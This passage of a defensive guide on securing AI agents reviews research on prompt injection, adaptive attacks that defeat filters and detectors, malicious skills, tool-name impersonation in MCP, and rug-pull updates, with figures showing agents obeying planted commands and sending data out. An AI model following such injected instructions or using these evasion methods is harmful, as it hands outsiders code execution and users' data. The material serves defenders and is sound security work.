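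The two tests measure different things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own results were worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach the office assistant. Results also depend on the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and 15 attempts raised that to 20%. The 20% figure is therefore not directly comparable to the scores above 97% that OpenAI reported on several tests of indirect injection. A fair comparison of two models uses figures from the same test with the same number of attempts.

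A good score also applies only to the model and setting tested. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and safeguards off. Newer models do not always do better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both models before OpenAI adjusted them. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, so the finding does not directly concern injection, but it is a reason to repeat injection tests after changing models.

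Another, newer problem with tests in general is that models may suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two latest models voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

These percentages measure how often an injection worked, not how often an outsider ran code, which also depends on the agent's tools.

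### Instructions and data share one channel

In his article, David C explains why he doubts that better filters will ever fully solve the problem. Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from what the user typed, so the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. Detection, delimiters and training are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks.

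He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. He advises designers to rely more on fixed limits on what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be unsuitable.

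This argument is based on how current models work, and David C words it cautiously, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission. Schneier goes further and writes that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but he presents this as already known and does not derive it. None of these statements is a formal impossibility result, which would have to specify what the filter can see, what the attacker can write and what counts as a failure.

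A filter that sees only a message's text cannot always tell whether an agent should act on it. Suppose an AI office assistant receives the message "Please replace the price list in the shared folder with the attached one." The assistant should do it if the sales manager sent the message, but not if a stranger did. The filter must give the same answer both times because the text is identical, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

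The proof explains why some attacks contain nothing suspicious for a filter to find, but it assumes that the filter examines only the text and that the same text can be either legitimate or malicious. A filter that also checked who sent the message could tell the two cases apart, unless an attacker had taken over the sales manager's account. The proof also doesn't cover limits placed on the agent after it has read the message.

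### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to test 12 published defences against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

Earlier evaluations mostly used a fixed set of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software that wasn't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues repeatedly wrote a piece of text, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. In one version, a language model wrote the attempts, and reinforcement learning improved the model over many rounds. Another version used an evolutionary search, in which a model produced variations on the most promising earlier attempts. The table gives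 the results of these automated attacks on the ten injection defences.

| Defence | Kind | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated user request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
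| Data Sentinel | Second model with a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, so the change of attacker accounts for nearly all of the difference. But the figures come from several benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences.

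One attack got past prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting the harmful steps as something the agent had to do before it could complete that request. The repetition did not help because the agent was still trying to fulfil the request. Another attack, which got past the Protect AI detector, read like a routine company policy about logging calendar changes, but the logging involved deleting a file. A detector strict enough to block that message would also block a lot of legitimate office mail.

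MELON failed in a different way. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the material the agent read. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the material and not from the user. An attacker who knew this could evade the check by adding a line to the material telling the agent to behave harmlessly whenever it was only summarising.

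Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants saw how the agent reacted and could revise their text, but did not know whether a defence was in place. They beat every challenge. In a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the contestants collectively succeeded in all, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

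The contest also gives some idea of how much extra work a defence makes for an attacker. With MELON switched on, the share of submissions that succeeded against one Gemini model fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, that share rose for five of the six models tested, so the filter gave those five no visible protection. It probably didn't make them easier to attack, though. Each comparison used a single task, and contestants may have tried better ideas in one challenge than in the other.

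The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power and used each detector's confidence score in their search against the detectors. A stranger emailing the office would have neither advantage and may never find out whether an email worked, so the success rate against the office is likely to be below nine in ten. But an attacker who knows which filter a company uses may be able to obtain a copy, practise on it in private and send only the finished message.

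Two later defences can be read as responses to the study. Nasr and colleagues had observed that, in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks fails, but training against attacks that keep improving gives some real resistance. GPT-Red applies the second approach to language models. An early version found an attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and Help Net Security reports that the same attack now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The small change in the Gray Swan results suggests that resistance to GPT-Red gives only partial protection against other attackers.

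*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks the agent's behaviour as well as the text it reads. An agent may propose sending an email because the user asked for it or because of instructions planted in a document. To tell these apart, the system reruns the last step before the agent acts, with instructions removed from the outside material, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. If the proposed action changes, the agent continues with the cleaned material. No attack succeeded in the paper's AgentDojo tests, and false alarms occurred in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. The paper also reports tests with adaptive attacks. A zero success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence by itself, since MetaSecAlign had also come close to zero there. A serious attempt to break the system by people who did not build it would be a more convincing test.

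### What a warning in the prompt achieves

Adding a warning is the easiest of these measures, and many developers will try it first. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested warnings on coding agents that work in a team. In their scenario, the attacker controls one component of a shared project, such as a service that another developer's agent has to call. When the agent runs a test, the service returns an error message that includes malicious instructions for fixing the error. The attack is zero-click because the developer has only asked for normal work.

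A coding agent cannot ignore error messages, because acting on them is a large part of its job. Fu and colleagues put the same attack text in three different places. A filter that examined only the words would have scored all three the same, but the attack's success rate varied widely. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded in 2.2% of trials when the text was in a file the agent read while debugging, 57.8% when it was in a log, and 97.8% when it was in an error returned by the agent's own test. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%.

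They then ran ten attacks with two kinds of added instruction. One was a general warning that test results and tool responses might contain unsafe instructions, and that the agent should reject harmful requests. The other was a specific policy listing what the agent must not do, such as reading secrets, changing permissions or installing packages that an attacker had chosen. They also paired each attack with a legitimate task that used the same or a similar operation, to measure how much useful work the instruction prevented. Each percentage below covers 150 trials.

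| Added instruction | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Specific policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Specific policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Without either instruction, the attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.7% on GPT-5.4-mini. The warning therefore had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and helped GPT-5.4-mini a little. The policy stopped most attacks, but with it GPT-5.4-mini refused or failed about four in five legitimate tasks.

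Two of the ten attacks matter most for remote code execution. One got the agent to install an untrusted software package, which can run its own code. The other added the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login to the machine. Under the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still installed the malicious package in 40% of trials, while completing every legitimate installation. GPT-5.4-mini never installed the malicious package but completed only 20% of the legitimate installations. Neither model added the attacker's key or a legitimate one.

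In one case the policy had the opposite of its intended effect. GPT-5.4-mini made a malicious change to file permissions in 60% of trials but a legitimate one in only 13.3%. Rules worked best when the attack had a feature that legitimate work lacks. For example, one attack trapped the agent in a loop of up to 100 retries. A rule against such loops stopped it completely on both models without blocking the legitimate version, which needed only one rebuild.

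Fu and colleagues also wrote the policy knowing which attacks it would face, an advantage a real policy would lack. Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker might respond by rewording the request. The commercial agents Codex and Claude Code, running the same two models without the added policy, refused every attempt to change file permissions when the message spelled out the command. When the message described the goal in ordinary language, Codex complied in 46.7% of trials and Claude Code in 40.0%.

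The experiments used a small to-do-list application and models that are no longer the newest. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the rates would be the same in real projects. A newer model might handle the warning better, but the difficulty would remain because whether a package should be installed can depend on who asked for it.

### Two sums for the office assistant

Suppose that the company from the earlier example adds a filter that misses 1% of attacks. That sounds safe for a single email, but anyone who has the address can send more than one. If an attacker makes 200 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

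1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%

The model may still ignore a message that gets through the filter. The calculation also depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and real attempts seldom are. If the attacker sends the same email 200 times, a filter that gives the same result for the same text will block all of them or none, and the chance of success stays near 1%. If the attacker learns something from each failure, the chance can rise above 87%. Once one wording works, the attacker can reuse it until somebody notices.

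Published tests also show that repeated attempts are not independent. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding within ten and would be practically certain to succeed within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, where independence would predict 99%.

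This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything, a difference that an average doesn't show. For the office, knowing whether a particular route, such as converted attachments, is easy to attack is more useful than knowing the average miss rate.

Different filters' mistakes are not independent either. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes were unrelated. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all BERT classifiers trained on similar material, so an attack phrased as ordinary office business is likely to get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

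Input filters also raise false alarms. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags about 100 legitimate ones, plus the one attack if it catches it. An office that receives 500 messages a day would therefore get about five false alarms every day and one real attack every 20 days.

This result holds even if the messages are not independent, because dependence doesn't change the average number of false alarms, though it can make them cluster. For example, a supplier's standard order form might trigger the filter every time, until staff learn to release anything that looks like it. An attacker who copied the form would then be more likely to have a malicious message released.

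The company also has to decide what happens to a flagged message. The assistant runs overnight, so a message held for human review waits until morning, and a deleted message may be a lost order. Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of legitimate messages trigger an alarm would still leave ten false alarms for each attack, and the filter would miss more attacks.

Both of the starting figures are invented, and a company should replace them with its own. Repeated attempts do help the defender in one way, by leaving traces. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. This only helps if someone is checking the records.

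### What a text filter never inspects

A filter can only act on text that passes through it. In the office assistant, a filter on the mailbox would miss calendar events unless the company also connected it to the calendar. It would also need to check attachments after the converter turns them into text, because the original file may differ from the text the model receives.

The converter update and converter bug paths don't need the model to follow an instruction, so they would stay open even if the company filtered everything the model reads and the model resisted every injection. To protect itself against a malicious converter, the company has to examine the converter's code, and the first chance to do that is before installing it.

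## Checking a tool before it is installed

The office assistant's document converter arrives as a package of code and text from another firm. Before installing it, the company can check who published it, what the model will read in its definition, what code it contains, which other software it depends on and what permissions it requests. Each of these needs its own check. For example, a valid signature can show that the package came from the right firm, but not that a document converter has a reason to use the network.

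### What happens when nobody checks

Skills show the problem clearly because almost anyone can publish one and an agent treats an installed skill's text as guidance. In February 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc spread password-stealing software through fake productivity skills on ClawHub, a public registry. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800. Both papers put the share at roughly 20% of the registry, so the counts may date from different stages of its growth.

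Most registries probably contain a smaller share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* also describes a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. That method could miss a skill that did nothing malicious while the researchers were watching.

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does once it has a malicious skill. They had six language models each write a harmless-looking skill around each of 471 real attack commands, which gave 2,826 skills. A typical skill presented the command as a required preparation step for ordinary development work. They then gave the skills to two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, and completed 5,629 runs.

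Gemini CLI tried to run the malicious command in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. Which model had written the skill made almost no difference. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the preparation step or mentioned it without running it. Qwen Code obeyed 38.5% of commands that sent data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

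These rates count attempted executions, so a sandbox might still have stopped some of the commands. Three language models judged the runs by majority vote. Their agreement on Qwen Code was no better than chance, so its rate is the less certain of the two, although the final labels closely matched those of human reviewers. The researchers wrote the skills themselves, so the results don't measure how common such skills are. They do show that a company can't leave the review to the agent. A developer who copies a skill from a marketplace or a colleague may assume that somebody else has checked it, and the agent will probably treat it as checked too.

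### What each check establishes

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a company that records the hash of the package it reviewed can later check whether another copy is identical. The hash doesn't show who made the package. If the only copy of the hash is on the download page, an intruder who replaces the package can replace the hash as well.

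A digital signature also lets a company check who published a package. The publisher signs the package with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. This works only if the company has the right public key, so it needs to get the key from somewhere an intruder in the download account couldn't change. The check also fails if someone steals the private key, because the thief can then produce valid signatures.

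A pin specifies which copy of a tool the client should accept. A version number is a weak pin if the publisher can put different files under the same number. A hash is stronger because it matches only one set of bytes. Plugin4Shell showed that some clients have failed to enforce their pins. Pinning a local package also doesn't prevent changes to code on a remote server. If the converter sent documents to its publisher's server for processing, the company could pin the small program that sends them but not the code that reads them.

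A registry is a catalogue from which people or clients download tools. It may check that a publisher controls the account or web domain in a tool's name, keep old versions unchanged and scan new packages, or it may do none of these. ClawHavoc's malicious packages were listed in a registry, so a listing by itself is poor evidence of safety. Before relying on a registry, a company should find out which of these protections it provides and whether they cover every version.

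Publishers usually distribute a built package, not the source code that a reviewer would read. A build attestation is a signed statement, normally from the build system, that records the source revision and the hash of the package built from it. The company can use it to link the package it received to the code it reviewed. An accurate attestation does not make the package safe if somebody put harmful code into the source.

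A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a package, with their versions. A document converter is likely to depend on other people's libraries for reading PDFs, spreadsheets and images, and those libraries may have their own dependencies. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents' data and tools, points out that common package managers allow code to run during installation, so some dependencies can act before anyone uses the converter. A company can use an SBOM to check its dependencies against lists of known flaws, and check again whenever somebody reports a new one. An SBOM is less useful if it leaves out components, and even a complete one does not establish that any component is safe.

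Permissions need a separate check, because a tool that isn't malicious can still have too much access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, in which Koc and colleagues noted that even a skill with harmless content can be dangerous if it gives the agent too much power. A declared list of permissions helps a reviewer spot this, for example if a converter lists shell access. But the tool can exceed those permissions unless the client or operating system enforces them.

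### What scanners add

Hashes, signatures and attestations establish where a package came from and whether it has changed, but not what it does. Somebody has to examine the package to learn that, and a public registry has too many packages for people to read them all. Scanners can help, but two recent studies show how easily they flag the wrong things.

*SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a scan of the main instruction files of 138,133 skills, which flagged 2,414 of them (1.75%). The researchers found that most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, such as penetration testing programs, which contain dangerous-looking commands and file locations because security work involves them. The scan did not cover the scripts that came with the skills, where harmful code usually sits, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a skill was safe.

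*MMSkillRisk* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which scanners miss malicious packages. The researchers hid malicious instructions in the pictures that a skill uses to teach the agent a task, and left nothing explicitly malicious in the skill's text. They ran five public scanners with default settings on 36 compromised packages and the 28 clean packages used to make them. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised packages. Even that figure overstates detection, since most of the alerts concerned material that was already in the clean version. The scanners mainly examined text and code, while the agent could also read the pictures.

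A scanner is still worth running because it takes little effort and may find a crude attack. But a reviewer should compare what the scanner reads with everything the agent reads, and should check any files the scanner didn't open, even if its report is clean.

### Why a familiar name proves nothing about origin

Even if the company has checked its converter thoroughly, the model might call a different one. Whoever runs an MCP server chooses its tools' names, and the June 2025 revision of the protocol requires a name to be unique only within one server. Two servers connected to the same client can therefore offer tools with the same name. A request meant for one provider's tool can then go to an attacker's tool, a failure that *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) calls tool-provider misbinding. The attacker only needs the user to have connected the attacker's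 server as well, and does not have to break into the client, the model or the legitimate server.

To find out what makes a model choose the wrong tool, the researchers set up a legitimate server with a tool that fetched a dataset and stored it, and a second server run by the attacker. They varied three features of the attacker's tool:

- Its name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the legitimate tool's name.
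- Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims of authority, such as being officially verified.
- Its input format either accepted the information needed for the task or asked for something unrelated.

This 2×3×2 design gives twelve conditions. The researchers tested five models in each, using ten wordings of the same request and repeating each wording five times, so every percentage below is based on 50 trials. The first number in each cell is the violation rate, or how often the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the clarification rate, or how often it asked the user or declined to choose. In the remaining trials, the model chose the legitimate tool.

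| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated name, with at most the description or the format matching (four conditions) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated name, copied description, matching format | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Unrelated name, authority claims, matching format | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
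| Same name only | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same name, matching format | 12 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same name, authority claims | 4 / 0 | 0 / 24 | 2 / 52 | 18 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description, matching format | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Same name, authority claims, matching format | 96 / 0 | 26 / 74 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

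Copying only a tool's name rarely fooled any model, but copying its name, description and input format together did. An attacker can copy all three from a public tool for free. When the name and description were both copied, changing the input format from unrelated to matching raised the average violation rate from zero to about 78%.

Half of the ten requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Three models still chose the attacker's tool in all 50 trials when everything matched, so the user's careful wording did not protect these models. The experiment doesn't explain why they didn't split their choices more evenly between two such similar tools, though the order in which a client lists its tools could be one cause.

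Forbidding duplicate names would not solve the problem either. An attacker's tool with an unrelated name, a matching format and a description full of authority claims still won half of the trials on DeepSeek V3. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that condition with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4's average violation rate rose from 4% to about 25% and varied a lot with the name. Letting the attacker offer several tools at once did not always help the attack. With the same name and a matching format, Qwen3.7 Max's rate rose from 40% with one attacking tool to 86% with three and 100% with ten, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 28% to zero.

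Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious model and mostly asked for clarification. That prevents a silent mistake, but the office assistant works through the night, when there may be nobody to answer. Anyone who does answer will need to see which server each tool comes from, since the tools' names and descriptions may be identical.

The rates come from a single task in which the attacker's server was already connected to the client, so they shouldn't be used to rank the models by safety. But the weakness doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a tool's name, description and input format can't prove who supplied it. The client has to record each tool's provider separately and enforce the choice of provider.

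### Three proposals for proving a tool's origin

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which providers sign their tool definitions. The provider uses its private key to sign the tool's name, description, input and output format, version and required permissions. The client gets the matching public key from the client's developer, a trusted registry or another certificate system. It checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and rejects or marks any tool that fails.

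The client stores a hash of each tool definition the user approves. If the tool's provider offers a new version, the client asks for approval again. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client reports tampering. In an extended design, the client accepts tokens from an identity provider, a service that verifies identities, so trust also depends on that service's keys. This design also adds a policy engine that can allow or refuse each call based on the caller, purpose and time.

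ETDI would have stopped the impersonation in the misbinding experiment if the client trusted only the legitimate provider's key. But its signature doesn't cover the tool's code. A provider can include a hash of its interface description, which lists the requests its server accepts, but different code can implement the same interface. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents after the provider changes the code on its server, while the name and version stay the same. The signature would still be valid if the signed definition and the interface also stayed the same.

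The paper includes pseudo-code and links to a demonstration, but reports no measurements. ETDI also relies on a user to approve new tools and versions, which is a problem for agents that run unattended. The office would need somebody to approve them during working hours, and the assistant would have to refuse anything unapproved until then.

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) starts from the server instead of the tool. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. It can also list the web hosts from which it is valid, so that an attacker cannot reuse it on another server.

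The organisation running the agent decides which signers to trust. Its client holds their public keys and the highest sensitivity level each signer may approve, and locks this list at startup. When the agent wants to use a server, the client looks up the signer, checks that its key has not expired and that it may approve the stated level, and then verifies the signature. Finally, it checks that the level is high enough for the data and that the server's host is on the list.

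The client keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each admitted server and refuses calls to any other tool before they reach the network. For the Gmail server that prompted the work, the list includes tools for searching mail and drafting messages but none for deleting everything. This would limit what an injected instruction could do with the server. However, neither the document nor the list covers the tools' definitions or code, so a permitted tool could still do something harmful.

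Metere has built the system into Enclawed, his company's agent software, and has tested it more than the other proposals have been tested. It passed all 48 main tests. In a larger set of tests, a language model produced 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the client rejected all of them. The client accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model had no signing key, so a correct program would reject all such attempts, however many there were. The tests are useful for finding mistakes in the program, and they found one in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to its host.

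The developer ran all of these tests itself. The Gmail test didn't show the signed server document working with an outside provider, because Google doesn't publish one. Enclawed instead relied on a locally signed connector that named Google's server and its permitted tools. An assessor should ask which edition a company runs, since a failed check blocks the connection in one edition and only produces a warning in the other.

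Agents usually choose a tool by how well its description seems to match the request, but an attacker may have written that description. In the *SoK* survey, Shiqi Yang and colleagues argue that tool execution should depend on "cryptographic provenance rather than semantic likelihood". An agent would use a tool because a verified record connects it to an approved provider, even if another tool's description fits the request better.

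They list four invariants, or conditions that must always hold for safe tool use:

- Identity integrity means that the tool is the one its identifier refers to.
- Semantic binding means that the user's intention leads to the right capability.
- Authority bounding keeps the tool within the permissions it should have.
- Implementation integrity means that the code that runs is the code that should run.

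Breaking any one of them can cause harm. The misbinding experiment broke identity integrity, and a harmful dependency would break implementation integrity. Models also sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. In another attack in the survey, an attacker registers such a name in advance and waits for an agent to install the package.

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues propose registries that bind tools to verified providers, and a verified system that maps each request to a tool. They do not specify what the provider would sign, who would hold the keys or how the registry would cover code, and they report no test of the idea, so it is best read as a requirement for future systems. A registry could confirm who provides a tool and, if it recorded hashes of the code, that the code matches the registered version. Semantic binding, which matches a request to the right tool,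 is harder because somebody still has to decide which tool should handle "sort out this invoice", and a signature cannot settle that. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can steer an agent into misusing a tool that has passed every check.

### What MCP and Agent Plugins require

The June 2025 revision of MCP requires none of these proposals. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, it does not require an identity that ties a tool to its provider across all the servers a client uses. Metere explains that web encryption and OAuth do not fill this gap. Web encryption can confirm that the client reached the address it was given, but an attacker can obtain a valid certificate for their own address. OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an online service, establishes what the user may do on the server. Neither establishes that the user's organisation has approved the server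 as a source of tools. An operator on a later revision should check whether it adds such a requirement and whether their client enforces it.

Agent Plugins 1.0, the shared format for skills and MCP settings, lets one plugin work in several products. Google joined as a core maintainer on the day of publication (Hou, Wang and Blount, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, 2026), and GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) covers support in three more products. The format is not meant to be a mark of quality, however widely it is adopted. Writing on behalf of the project's steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, Kirschner (2026) says that publisher identity, provenance, signatures, permissions, approval, sandboxing and updates remain the client's responsibility.

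According to Agent Plugins' *Plugin manifest*, the file that describes a plugin only has to identify the version of the format and name the plugin. The plugin's own version number is optional, and without one a reviewer has to use a hash or a source revision to identify the copy they approved. The format doesn't require any particular registry, so nothing in it prevents two publishers from using the same name.

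One rule in the Agent Plugins specification has a direct security purpose. Clients must reject file paths in the package that lead outside the plugin's own folder. But they must not apply this rule to command arguments, which they must treat as plain text. A plugin could therefore pass the path check and still start its server with an argument that points to a file elsewhere on the machine, so a reviewer has to read the start command as well as the files in the plugin's folder.

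A plugin may also contain folders that only particular clients use. Kirschner's example has a folder for hooks, which typically run scripts at set moments. Two companies could therefore install the same plugin in different clients and run different code. If the office relies on someone else's review of a plugin, that review should have covered the client the office uses.

### Admitting the converter step by step

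Suppose the office assistant's converter is an Agent Plugin that contains a local MCP server, a skill and a program for reading documents. The company has chosen the publisher and wants to install one version.

The company first gets the publisher's public key from the publisher's main website and confirms it with the contact named in its contract, so that an intruder in the download account can't supply a false one. It then downloads the package to a disposable machine that holds no company files, checks the signature and computes the hash. It doesn't install the package yet, because installation may run code. If the publisher doesn't sign its packages, the company can still record the hash, but it has no proof of origin beyond the account the file came from.

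Next, the company checks the build attestation. The hash in the attestation must match the package, the source must be in the publisher's own repository, and the signature must come from a build system the company has reason to trust. Whoever reviews the source should read the revision named in the attestation, which may not be the newest. Without an attestation, the company can build the package from source itself or have somebody examine the package directly, though both take more work.

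The reviewer then compares the SBOM with the package's contents and looks up each component in a database of known flaws. The libraries that open documents deserve the most attention, because the converter will feed them files from strangers. The reviewer also checks whether the installer downloads anything. If it fetches the latest version of a library during installation, the package's hash does not cover that library, and two installations of the same converter may differ. The company should require a fixed list of dependencies with a hash for each.

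After that, a reviewer reads everything the model will receive, including the tool definition, the skill and any pictures. A converter's definition should explain which file types it accepts and what it returns. If the skill has a required setup step that runs a command, the company should find out exactly what the command does before continuing, because the experiment with 2,826 skills showed that the assistant is unlikely to question it. The reviewer also reads the command that starts the server, its arguments and any folder meant for the assistant's client.

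A tool should have only the permissions its job requires. The converter has to read one attachment and return its text, so it doesn't need a shell, a network connection or the rest of the company's shared files. If its manifest requests any of these, the company can ask the publisher why and look for a simpler converter if the answer is unconvincing. Besides writing down these limits, the company has to enforce them, because the assistant's account currently gives the converter access to all the shared files, whatever its manifest lists.

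The company can now install the converter on the disposable machine and convert some sample documents. Vaughan recommends trying one low-risk function first, then checking which files changed, which commands ran and which hosts the plugin contacted. For this converter, any outgoing connection would be a reason to stop. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the converter could act maliciously only on a certain date or with a certain kind of document.

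If the converter passes, the company records what it approved:

- the publisher and its public key
- the version and the hash of the package
- the list of dependencies and their hashes
- the hash of the tool definition
- the permissions and the name of each permitted tool
- who carried out the review and when

The company then sets the client to accept only that hash and to send conversion requests only to that provider's tool, even if another server offers one with the same name. It also has to turn off the converter's automatic updater, or the first update will replace the version it reviewed.

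A small company may be unable to review the converter's source code or pay someone else to do it. It can still complete most of the other steps in an afternoon if the publisher supplies signatures, attestations and an SBOM. It should then record that nobody reviewed the code and run the converter with as little access as possible, because it knows where the program came from but not what it does.

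## Checking again at every update, load and call

The company has now approved one version of the converter and recorded its hash. The hash covers only the files as they were on the day of the review, but the assistant may use the converter for years. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the textbook example, a program confirms that a file is safe to open, and somebody swaps the file in the fraction of a second before the program opens it. With an agent's tools, the gap between check and use can last for months, and an ordinary update can change the tool in that time.

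In a rug pull, an attacker exploits this gap by offering a harmless tool, waiting for people to approve it and then changing it. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe the version in which a trusted server replaces its tool definition, and note that many clients never recheck a definition. A publisher can do the same with code. The email package postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until somebody added one line that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing message. It reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. A careful review of any earlier release would have found nothing wrong, but a client that enforced version pins would have kept users on the earlier release they had pinned.

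### MCPoison and approval by name

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a simple form of this problem in 2025. It asked users to approve each MCP server listed in a project's settings, but tied the approval to the server's name. Someone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then change the command under the same name. Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Check Point Research found the flaw and called it MCPoison. Cursor responded by asking for approval whenever an entry changes.

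In a related flaw, CurXecute, Cursor started newly added entries without confirmation. Text the agent fetched through one MCP server could therefore lead it to add and start another. The Hacker News (2025) reports a CVSS score of 8.6 and says Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025.

Asking for approval again whenever an entry changes is better than trusting its name, but it covers only the entry. If the command fetches and runs the latest version of a package, the package can change while the entry stays the same. The approval has to cover the code as well, which can be done by pinning the package.

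### Plugin4Shell

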